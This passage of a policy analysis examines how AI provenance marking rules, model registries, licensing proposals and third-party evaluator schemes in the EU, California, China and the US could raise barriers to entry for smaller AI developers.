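At the end of the chain, the record has to stay with the output, and providers mainly use two techniques to keep it there. The first is signed metadata. The software records in the file that AI generated it, then adds a digital signature that reveals any later change. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. Signed metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, the second technique, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that people don't notice but software can detect. It is harder to separate from the content than metadata is, but a checker needs the right detector to find it.

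Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs so that software can recognise them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment postponing the Act's high-risk rules did not change the substance of this duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how firms can comply. Signatories generally apply both signed metadata and a watermark to images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text does not need even that.

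California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires large generative AI services to provide visible and machine-readable disclosures and a public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The table takes its California dates from that source and its EU dates from Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

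| Date | Place | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new generative AI systems | Mark outputs |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Deployers | Label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large generative AI services | Disclose AI content and offer a detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of systems already on the market in August | Mark outputs |
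| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data in users' content |
| 2 February 2027 | EU | Providers that signed the Code | Make watermark detection work across providers |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

The EU duty applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. It therefore covers firms that build applications on somebody else's model, as Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out. Open-source systems must also comply, although Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission treats open-source components, such as a standalone model, differently. An early draft of the Code would have required model providers that signed it to build in marking. The final version only encourages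 them to do so, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

This division of work could favour closed models. A startup that rents a model from a large signatory may receive outputs that already carry both marks, while one that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may have to add them itself. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked for the Code to place stronger requirements on open-weight models. That could shift some work from small deployers to the model's publisher, but the publisher may be a volunteer project, and people who download a model can often switch off its marking.

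California law prohibits hosting platforms from distributing generative AI systems that don't comply with its requirements, with penalties of $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. A cautious host might find it easier to remove an obscure project than to check it, while keeping models from well-known companies.

### Who controls the standards and the screens

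The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, interprets the EU Code as describing C2PA without naming it, because no other technology meets the Code's test for signed metadata (IPTC, 2026). Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the C2PA coalition in 2021, and Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI have since joined its steering committee. So several leading developers help write the standard that their smaller competitors will use.

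A newcomer can write C2PA metadata without the coalition's permission, because the specification is public and free software implements it. Getting others to trust the signature is harder. Software that checks a file needs a list of certificates it accepts, and a valid signature from an unlisted company may look no better to the viewer than an unknown source. This is a minor burden if joining the list is inexpensive and the criteria are clear, but if joining takes months, it delays every new provider.

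A developer can use a different technique but has to show regulators that it works at least as well. Developers that don't sign the Code face a similar burden. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says they may have to compare their own measures with the Code and answer more requests for information. A small firm without lawyers probably has no practical choice but to sign, which strengthens the position of whichever standard the Code favours.

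Firms that own cameras, browsers and platforms have a further advantage because they decide where a label appears and what it looks like. Google makes phones, a browser, a search engine, a video platform and AI models. It could recognise its own watermark in all these products while a rival waited for access. The California rule partly guards against this by requiring large platforms, from 2027, to detect provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", whoever created the content. But a new and better standard would not qualify until many firms had adopted it.

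Watermarks are further from a common standard than metadata is. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes fact checkers uploading an image to each provider's website in turn. A busy fact checker will probably try only the three or four largest providers. The Code should help, since by February 2027 providers must either use a shared system for routing queries or include a signpost to the right detector. There is no good evidence yet that any platform has treated rivals' labels worse than its own.

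There is also no good public data on what marking costs a small provider. Faegre Drinker reports that cost alone does not excuse a provider from the duty to mark, though regulators may consider it when judging what is proportionate. Detection tools must generally be free to use, but Slaughter and May notes that smaller signatories may charge a fee if the tools are expensive to run.

### What customers ask of suppliers

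Deployers pass many of their legal duties on to suppliers as conditions of sale. Faegre Drinker advises companies to specify in their contracts which side will mark and detect AI-generated content. A bank might also ask for technical documentation, a security certificate, test results and an indemnity, a promise to cover the bank's losses if someone sues it over the model.

Most of this paperwork is a fixed cost, so a large supplier pays less for it per sale. A small supplier may also have to fill in each customer's own questionnaire, because it lacks the bargaining power to refuse.

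Copyright indemnities favour large suppliers even more. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began offering them to paying business customers in 2023, subject to conditions. Open models under standard permissive licences come "as is", so a customer that downloads one bears the copyright risk unless a reseller or cloud company takes it on.

A small supplier can sign the same promise, but the promise is worth only as much as the supplier can pay. Jing's formula for when copyright owners sue can be adapted to show this. The expected value of an indemnity to the customer is:

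p × min(L, A)

Suppose a customer faces a 2% chance of a successful claim that would lose it $10 million. An indemnity from a large supplier that can cover the full loss is worth $200,000. From a startup that can pay only $1 million, it is worth $20,000. The startup would have to cut its price by $180,000 to make up the difference, which is more than many software contracts are worth. Insurance could close part of the gap, but an insurer would want to see provenance records that most open models lack.

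Websites made a similar choice after the GDPR, when many dropped small vendors and kept Google. But small suppliers may be willing to negotiate terms or open their records, and an open-weight model lets a customer run its own tests and keep using the same version for years. These advantages matter most to customers with technical staff. A clinic that only wants to know who is responsible if something goes wrong will probably still choose the better-known supplier.

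### Identity checks by cloud companies

Governments could also make cloud companies keep records on their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases this proposal on banking, where firms have to verify who their customers are and act against illegal transfers. Cloud companies would verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to train an advanced model, record how much they used and, in some cases, cut off customers that broke the rules. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers and reports on the powerful models they trained, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

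Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could do much of this with information they already hold, such as bills and basic data on how customers use the hardware. They could probably tell from this whether a customer was training a large model, but they would have to look at the customer's code to tell what data it was using or whether it had run a particular safety test.

Such checks would make cloud companies gatekeepers for developers that may compete with them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the concern but expect a limited effect on competition, because the checks would apply only to workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. This reasoning holds for small developers, who would fall below the threshold, but it is less convincing for a new frontier developer, because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute and some of them sell their own models.

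Keeping records probably adds little to what a cloud company already knows about such a customer. The power to stop a training run matters much more. Suppose a newcomer rents a cluster for $1 million a day and the cloud company suspends the run for 20 days while it investigates a suspected violation. If the newcomer has to keep paying, it loses $20 million and nearly three weeks, even if it did nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues say the rules should cover internal use too, but Google would then be checking its own developers, and a company has less reason to be suspicious of itself. Letting a regulator decide on suspensions and giving customers a quick appeal would reduce the risk to newcomers.

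### When suppliers do only the visible part

If customers award contracts based on paperwork, suppliers have a reason to produce it without making their products much safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this problem with one supplier and one customer. The supplier first decides how much to spend on reducing the risk of harm and how easy to make its system to inspect, for example by documenting it. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and there is evidence, the supplier pays a penalty.

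The customer buys only if the documentation meets a fixed minimum. Exceeding that minimum would cost the supplier money, win it no extra sales and make any fault easier to prove, so the supplier does exactly the minimum. This assumes that customers don't reward better documentation, which may be wrong for a hospital or a bank.

Monitoring helps the customer only if it can act on what it finds, by demanding compensation or leaving. Switching costs weaken that threat, so a locked-in customer monitors less. The supplier is then less likely to face a penalty and spends less on safety. With the numbers in Burnat and Davidson's example, the two choices are:

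m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + Δ

Here m is the customer's monitoring and e is the supplier's reduction of risk. Without any effort by the supplier, the probability of harm is 0.6, so e cannot exceed 0.6 and expected harm is 0.6 − e. The documentation floor is 0.2 and s is the switching cost. Δ is the extra exposure to penalties from independent audits, which find evidence without help from the supplier or the customer.

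With high lock-in (s = 9) and no independent audit, the customer does almost no monitoring (m = 0.03). The supplier reduces the risk by 0.23, which leaves expected harm at 0.37. The first three rows of the table are Burnat and Davidson's results, and the last two follow from their equations.

| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Monitoring (m) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
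| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Portability | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Portability and audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High lock-in, audit | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High lock-in, documentation floor raised to 0.4 | 9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Portability, which makes it easier to change supplier, lowers expected harm to 0.27. Adding independent audit brings it to zero, but audit alone does the same (fourth row). In this example, any Δ above about 0.42 is enough, whatever the switching cost. Portability alone would leave expected harm at about 0.21 even with no switching costs.

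In the last row, doubling the documentation floor lowers expected harm slightly more than portability does, because documentation in this model helps uncover faults. Requiring longer documents with no useful evidence in them would not have this effect.

Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, so the drop from 0.37 to 0.27 is not an estimate of the effect's size in a real market. The result of zero harm also comes from the model's simple equations. Because the model has a single supplier and takes the switching cost as given, it can show how lock-in might affect safety, but not whether a rule keeps other suppliers out or whether regulation causes lock-in.

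Regulation could cause lock-in if a customer's own approvals are tied to a particular model. Suppose a bank has spent $300,000 assessing one supplier's model and would have to repeat the work for another. A rival would have to save the bank more than $300,000 to make switching worthwhile. That figure would be lower if test results and documents came in a standard format that the bank could reuse. It is not yet known how often AI rules create such costs.

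### How open standards could help newcomers

Standard records could also make entry easier. The EU Code lets providers use other companies' marking tools, and its drafters expect open standards to lower costs. Suppose entering a market for image software costs $2 million and building a marking system from scratch costs another $400,000. In the Cournot model used earlier, the extra cost lowers N + 1 by about 9%, where N is the number of firms. If a free tool cuts the marking cost to $40,000, N + 1 falls by about 1%.

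Small firms seem willing to sign the Code. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, and about half were small and recent companies. This is only modest evidence that the Code is affordable, because the duties had not yet started to apply and more organisations had signed the section for deployers, who mostly have to add labels, than the section for providers.

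Credible records may be worth more to an unknown supplier than to a famous one. Suppose customers would pay $100,000 for a reliable system and nothing for an unreliable one, and believe that half of unknown suppliers are unreliable. They will offer a newcomer $50,000. If a certificate costs $20,000 and only reliable suppliers can earn it, a reliable newcomer can charge $100,000 and keep $80,000 after paying for the certificate. A well-known company could already charge the full price, so the certificate would only add to its costs.

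The benefit disappears if an unreliable supplier can get the same certificate by filling in a template. Customers would keep offering $50,000, and the newcomer would have spent $20,000 for nothing.

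## Registering, testing and licensing advanced models

A certificate helps an unknown supplier only if somebody competent has checked the product. Governments can organise this check for the most capable AI models in several ways. A register records that a model exists and what its developer reports about it. A duty to test and publish requires the developer to measure the model's dangers and disclose the results, often alongside an outside opinion. Under model approval, a regulator or authorised body can block the model's release.

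Registration, testing and licensing rules would place very different burdens on a startup that has just trained its first frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available. Under a simple registration rule, the startup could submit a form and release the model the same day. A testing rule would require it to find people who can judge whether the model would help someone build a weapon, but the startup would still decide when to release. A licensing rule would make it wait for someone else's approval while it kept paying its staff.

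| | Register | Duty to test and publish | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer submits | A description of the model, its training and its security | Test results, a safety plan and incident reports | The same material, and usually access to the model |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | A regulator or authorised body |
| Waiting time | None, if the agency only files the form | As long as the tests take | Until the decision, plus any repeat tests |
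| Where a newcomer may lose out | Customers may demand proof of registration | Evaluators may be scarce or expensive | Delay, officials' discretion and security requirements |

A register works like an approval requirement, even if the law doesn't call it one, when officials can delay an entry and customers are not allowed to use an unlisted model.

### The licensing debate of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw those licences. He said he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source developers.

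In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha and colleagues doubted that a government could run such a scheme. They assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found similar obstacles in all four. It was unclear which agency should be in charge or how to stop the scope from growing. Experts had also not agreed on how to measure whether a model was trustworthy, so an examiner would have to rely mostly on personal judgement.

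In a June 2023 essay, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan objected to licensing itself, arguing that falling training costs would make it hard to enforce and that it would concentrate the market. If most products ran on a few companies' models, a single flaw could affect all those products.

Their point about enforcement is stronger now, because open-weight models match the best public closed models within a few months. A regulator that refuses one developer's model may only delay the capability, unless the refusal also covers models that people can download from abroad.

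### The 2024 registry proposal

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter system, in which each country would keep a database of frontier models and developers would have to enter a model before releasing it. The entry would give the model's size and training compute, the amount, type and origin of its training data, a general description of its design, its security measures and the results of the developer's own tests. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year and could register similar models as a family.

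McKernon and colleagues left out licensing and mandatory standards because they thought safety tests were too immature to enforce with confidence. They also warned that reporting duties might one day apply to startups and should not exceed what a small organisation can handle. A registry entry should be cheap, since the developer already has most of the information. Even 500 hours at $150 an hour would cost $75,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

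The method of enforcement could affect competition far more. Firms that use a frontier model, or sell access to one, would have to check that it was on the register. Each registered model would have a unique identifier, a digital certificate and a symbol that customers could recognise. Firms that used an unregistered model could be fined, with fines for large organisations reaching up to a substantial percentage of turnover. McKernon and colleagues compare this with pharmacies, which must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. The government would need fewer inspectors because customers would do much of the checking.

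The rule would apply only to models powerful enough to require registration, but a buyer often cannot tell whether an unlisted model is exempt or illegal. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to reassure large clients by guaranteeing that their models are registered or demonstrably fall below the threshold. An exempt startup would therefore still have to show customers evidence that its model is exempt. Some buyers would probably choose a listed model to avoid checking that evidence, much as websites kept Google after the GDPR.

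If a foreign developer published a powerful open-weight model and never registered it, local firms could not use it, even though no official had found anything wrong with it. The firms could not easily register it because they would not know how the developer had trained it. A government could reduce these problems by listing models automatically on submission, publishing a list of known exempt models and accepting partial entries from users of open-weight models.

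### China's filing system

China has run a mandatory register for longer than any other large country. According to McKernon and colleagues, its 2021 rules required providers of certain algorithms, mainly those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, to submit basic facts and a self-assessment within 10 days of launch. Further rules in 2022 and 2023 extended the system. For public generative AI services, the filing now works more like an approval, because officials test the model before they list it.

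China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. These totals suggest that many suppliers can get through a filing system with real checks, although a large company may have several entries. They do not show how many developers gave up or how long the others waited. The system also mainly controls content, so it is an imperfect guide to tests for catastrophic risks.

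A firm that builds an application on a registered Chinese model can use a simpler local procedure. This lowers deployers' costs but gives them another reason to choose a supplier that is already registered. The third-party rule that McKernon and colleagues propose would probably also encourage deployers to choose registered suppliers.

### Three executives' proposals from 2026

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published plans for regulating frontier models in June and July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that all three want outsiders to examine such models before the public can use them. The executives disagree about who should make the final decision.

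#### An aviation-style regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft and wants a regulator similar to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

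The Advanced AI Framework from Anthropic (2026), the company Amodei leads, sets out the details. The proposed rules are less like aircraft certification than his comparison suggests, because a developer would not have to wait a fixed period or obtain a certificate before release. The developer would have to publish a safety plan, a system card (a summary of tests and capabilities) with each major new model, and a risk report every six months. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days and engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review.

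A government agency could step in if the developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

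Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, could not act solely on its own assessment of risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. Axios writes that Amodei wants a power to block releases in place from the first day, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, accepts that governments could start with a lighter approach.

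#### An industry-funded standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an AI oversight body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier and update its tests perhaps every three months.

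At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The same rule could apply to foreign and open-weight frontier models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

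#### An international forum

Altman's 2026 plan is less detailed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants government representatives and independent experts to agree on standards and analyse models' capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. His examples include international aviation rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes.

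Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman's idea came up when AI executives met national leaders at the G7 summit in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports common standards but argues that governments and civil society should help write them. SiliconANGLE notes that enforcement is unresolved, because outsiders can see little of how a company trains a model.

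OpenAI has proposed an evaluator for the United States that could not stop a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company therefore wants a weaker domestic check than its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for in 2023. It would prefer state laws to lead to a national standard and then to a global framework, according to Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

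| | Aviation-style regulator | Industry-funded body | International forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An agency or authorised private evaluators | The body, federal agencies and outside auditors | Independent experts, in a role still to be defined |
| Wait before release | No fixed period | Up to 30 days | Not specified |
| What happens to an unsafe model | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use | Nothing binding at first, then exclusion from the US market | The developer could lose access to technology and markets |
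| Who pays | The developer, a common fund or the government | Mostly industry | Not specified |

### Whether newcomers face a steeper climb

Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, claims that Amodei wants rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

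Hassabis and Anthropic both answer that their rules would exempt smaller developers. But an exemption does not help a startup about to cross the threshold, which is the firm most likely to challenge the leaders.

#### Delay

A review that takes 30 days for everyone does not change who releases first, but it costs more for a newcomer with nothing else to sell. If the newcomer spends $50 million a month, a 30-day wait adds $50 million to its cost of entry. If entry otherwise costs $1 billion, the Cournot formula used earlier implies that N + 1, where N is the number of firms, falls by about 2%. A six-month wait would cost $300 million and lower N + 1 by about 12%. These figures are upper estimates, since staff can do other useful work while they wait.

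The length of the wait also depends on whether the model passes the first time. If each review takes T days and the chance of failing is p each time, the expected wait is:

T / (1 − p)

This leaves out the time needed to fix the model. If T is 30 days, an experienced developer with a 10% chance of failing can expect to wait 33 days. A newcomer with a 50% chance can expect to wait 60 days, which costs it an extra $44 million. If the newcomer's model is no more dangerous and fails only because the newcomer doesn't know what the examiners want, that $44 million is a barrier to entry even in Stigler's narrow sense.

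Hassabis's plan could give the leading laboratories a head start in its early years, because the standards body would develop its first tests in consultation with them. He wants the body to write its own secret tests later, mainly so that developers cannot tailor their models to them. That would also remove the head start. Until then, publishing practice tests and giving first-time applicants detailed feedback would help reduce it.

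#### Discretion

An official who can judge each case freely may favour a well-known company or one with friends in government. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic's draft includes equal treatment and a fast appeal to the courts. Both would help a newcomer, though an appeal is more useful to a firm that can afford lawyers and stay in business until the court rules.

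Replacing discretion with a fixed checklist can create unnecessary work. Amodei writes that under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take 95% of the compliance effort. Since such fixed costs are a larger burden for small firms, a newcomer would benefit most from a short list of tests and a deadline for the decision.

Identical penalties can also have unequal effects. An established developer banned from releasing further models would still earn money from its older ones, while a newcomer whose first model failed would have no income. Anthropic's proposal that the agency seek a correction before lifting the ban could put heavy pressure on a newcomer, even over a paperwork mistake. A short period to correct missing documents would reduce that risk without letting a dangerous model onto the market.

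#### Security and open-weight models

Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect against outside hackers and disloyal staff throughout development, and to run regular penetration tests. Much of the cost is fixed, but small companies need this protection too, since a thief can misuse their frontier models as easily as a large company's.

More money would not solve the security problem for open-weight developers, because they publish the files that a security programme would protect. They also cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it, so a regulator that could limit a closed model later has good reason to be stricter with an open one before release. This stricter treatment may be justified on safety grounds, but it would weaken the main competitive check on the leading developers. Hassabis offers open-source developers seats on the board, which gives them a say in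 writing the tests but does not guarantee that an open model could pass.

#### Reputation and access

Hassabis expects official "Frontier Lab" status to "carry significant prestige", and he presents this as a benefit open to anyone who builds a good enough model. But the prestige could add to the risk that exempt startups lose sales to rivals whose models have passed the tests. A low-priced voluntary review would help smaller developers compete.

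The power to coordinate a slowdown could help newcomers. If only the leaders paused, developers behind the frontier would catch up until they reached the threshold themselves. A long pause covering everyone above the threshold would instead preserve the ranking that existed when it began.

Altman responds that his forum would spread the benefits of AI beyond a handful of companies. Access to the best models would help countries and deployers. It would help a rival developer much less, because the rival wants to sell its own model. The threat of losing access could also make customers reluctant to buy from a developer outside the forum.

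### Voluntary commitments and Illinois's audit law

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the controls they accepted. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, engage an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

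The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

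Only the signatories promised anything, so the accord places no burden on newcomers for now. But according to Mascellino, the six will also meet regularly under the accord to establish standards and best practices, which the government may eventually turn into law. The longer-term risk is that other developers, including Amazon, would have to follow rules their competitors drafted.

Unlike the accord, Illinois's requirement for yearly independent audits is binding. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, S.B. 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. The auditor does not approve models, and the developer still decides when to release them. DLA Piper (2026) finds the rest of the law very similar to those of California and New York.

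The law takes effect in January 2027, but its audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, so a frontier developer could hardly avoid them all. The 2028 start gives newcomers time to prepare, but by then the accord's signatories should have had auditors for a year, and those auditors may have built their methods around the leading developers' documents.

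### Bills in Congress and informal approval

Three bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might need both federal approval and an Illinois audit for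 the same model.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards. It included audits, and its requirements varied with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

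Even without these bills, developers may need government approval to release models. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models. OpenAI then agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

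Informal approval may be worse for a newcomer than a written rule. Anthropic and OpenAI could negotiate with senior officials, but a startup might not know whom to call, what evidence to bring or when to expect an answer. A law with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would add paperwork, but it would reduce the value of political connections. The choice between MONITOR and the present arrangement is therefore partly a choice between barriers to entry.

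### The shortage of independent evaluators

Most of these plans depend on independent evaluators, but few exist. Anthropic acknowledges that there is not yet a mature group of such organisations, and the Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal. Evaluators need rare technical skills and access to unreleased models. Under Anthropic's framework, they would also need strong security, because a thief could steal a model from the evaluator instead of the developer. That requirement makes sense, but it will keep some small evaluators out.

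A shortage of evaluators could give large clients priority. Suppose evaluators can complete 20 reviews a year in total, but six large developers want three each and five newcomers want one each, making 23 requests. If evaluators serve the large developers first because they are regular clients, three of the five newcomers (60%) have to wait. If evaluators instead drew lots among all 23 requests, each request would have a 13% chance of having to wait.

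Anthropic's framework could make a long wait for an evaluator especially harmful, because an agency could act against a developer whose evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. A newcomer that could not book a good evaluator might then have to hold back a safe model. To avoid this, a law could extend the deadline for a developer that applied in time but found no evaluator free.

#### How payment can favour large clients

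When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to keep it happy. A simple formula shows when leniency pays:

q × f × Y > r × L

Here f is the client's yearly fee, Y is the number of years the evaluator hopes to keep the client, and q is the chance of losing the client after a critical report. The chance that someone exposes a lenient report is r, and the evaluator's resulting loss is L.

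If a leading developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year, the evaluator hopes to keep it as a client for four years, and a critical report has a 50% chance of driving it away, then the expected loss from a critical report is $10 million. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of costing the evaluator $50 million, the expected loss is only $5 million, so the evaluator does better to be lenient. With a newcomer that pays $500,000 a year, the expected loss from a critical report is only $1 million, so the evaluator does better to be strict. These numbers are invented, but they show how a conflict of interest can give a large developer a competitive advantage, since it might pass an evaluation that a small developer with the same model would fail.

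Credit ratings offer a precedent. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and reliance on their ratings contributed to the subprime mortgage crisis, as McKernon and colleagues recall. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that investors demanded higher returns on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers during the 2004–2006 boom. The large issuers' securities later lost more value. This suggests that the agencies had been more generous to their biggest customers and that investors suspected it.

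McKernon and colleagues also mention Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft on behalf of the FAA. Investigators later found shortcomings in that certification. This is a warning for Amodei's comparison, since the FAA, which he admires, also came to rely on the industry's staff.

FINRA, Hassabis's model, also has a mixed record. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. A former enforcement chief said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay than to comply. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved a "restricted" label in the first year FINRA could apply one, but FINRA applied it to none. These are critics' accounts, not a full assessment, but they suggest that an industry-funded regulator may be too gentle with the firms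 that pay most of its budget.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a different objection to Hassabis's plan, according to Kahn. He wanted a clear timetable for making the plan mandatory, and he wanted independent audits to check whether companies met the standards. Those audits would limit favouritism only if the companies did not choose the auditors.

### Other ways to pay and assign evaluators

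Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. The effect on newcomers depends on how the cost is split. If ten developers shared a $200 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a firm with half the total revenue would pay $100 million and one with 0.5% would pay $1 million. Revenue-based contributions favour small firms but make the fund dependent on two or three large ones. Those firms would have less influence if the law fixed their payments and somebody else ran the fund.

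Even with a common fund, developers could still choose the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. An evaluator assigned at random cannot win future work by pleasing a client. Random assignment would not end a shortage of evaluators, but the same system could include a fair queue.

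*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides unusually good evidence for combining these ideas. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether safeguards on an AI model are strong enough.

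Political resistance may be a bigger obstacle than the design. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required only a study, and the assignment system was never created.

#### Testing by a public agency

A government agency could test models itself, as Anthropic hopes one eventually will. McKernon and colleagues also prefer to keep registers inside government, partly so that officials gain technical experience. Public testing could be free for developers, and an agency has no commercial reason to serve its largest client first. The agency would need enough staff to avoid a queue and salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

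Its independence from politics would matter just as much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing and standards body in the Commerce Department, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months in the job. Kahn reports that observers thought the center had lost influence in power struggles within the administration, which had already replaced an earlier choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. A newcomer might reasonably worry about depending on such an agency for permission to sell its only product. The risk would be smaller if the agency only published its test results and a separate body decided on approvals.

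#### Competing licensed regulators

Hadfield and Clark proposed another approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would monitor the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that performed badly. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amodei includes this approach as an option in his own plan. Hadfield also helped write the registry proposal.

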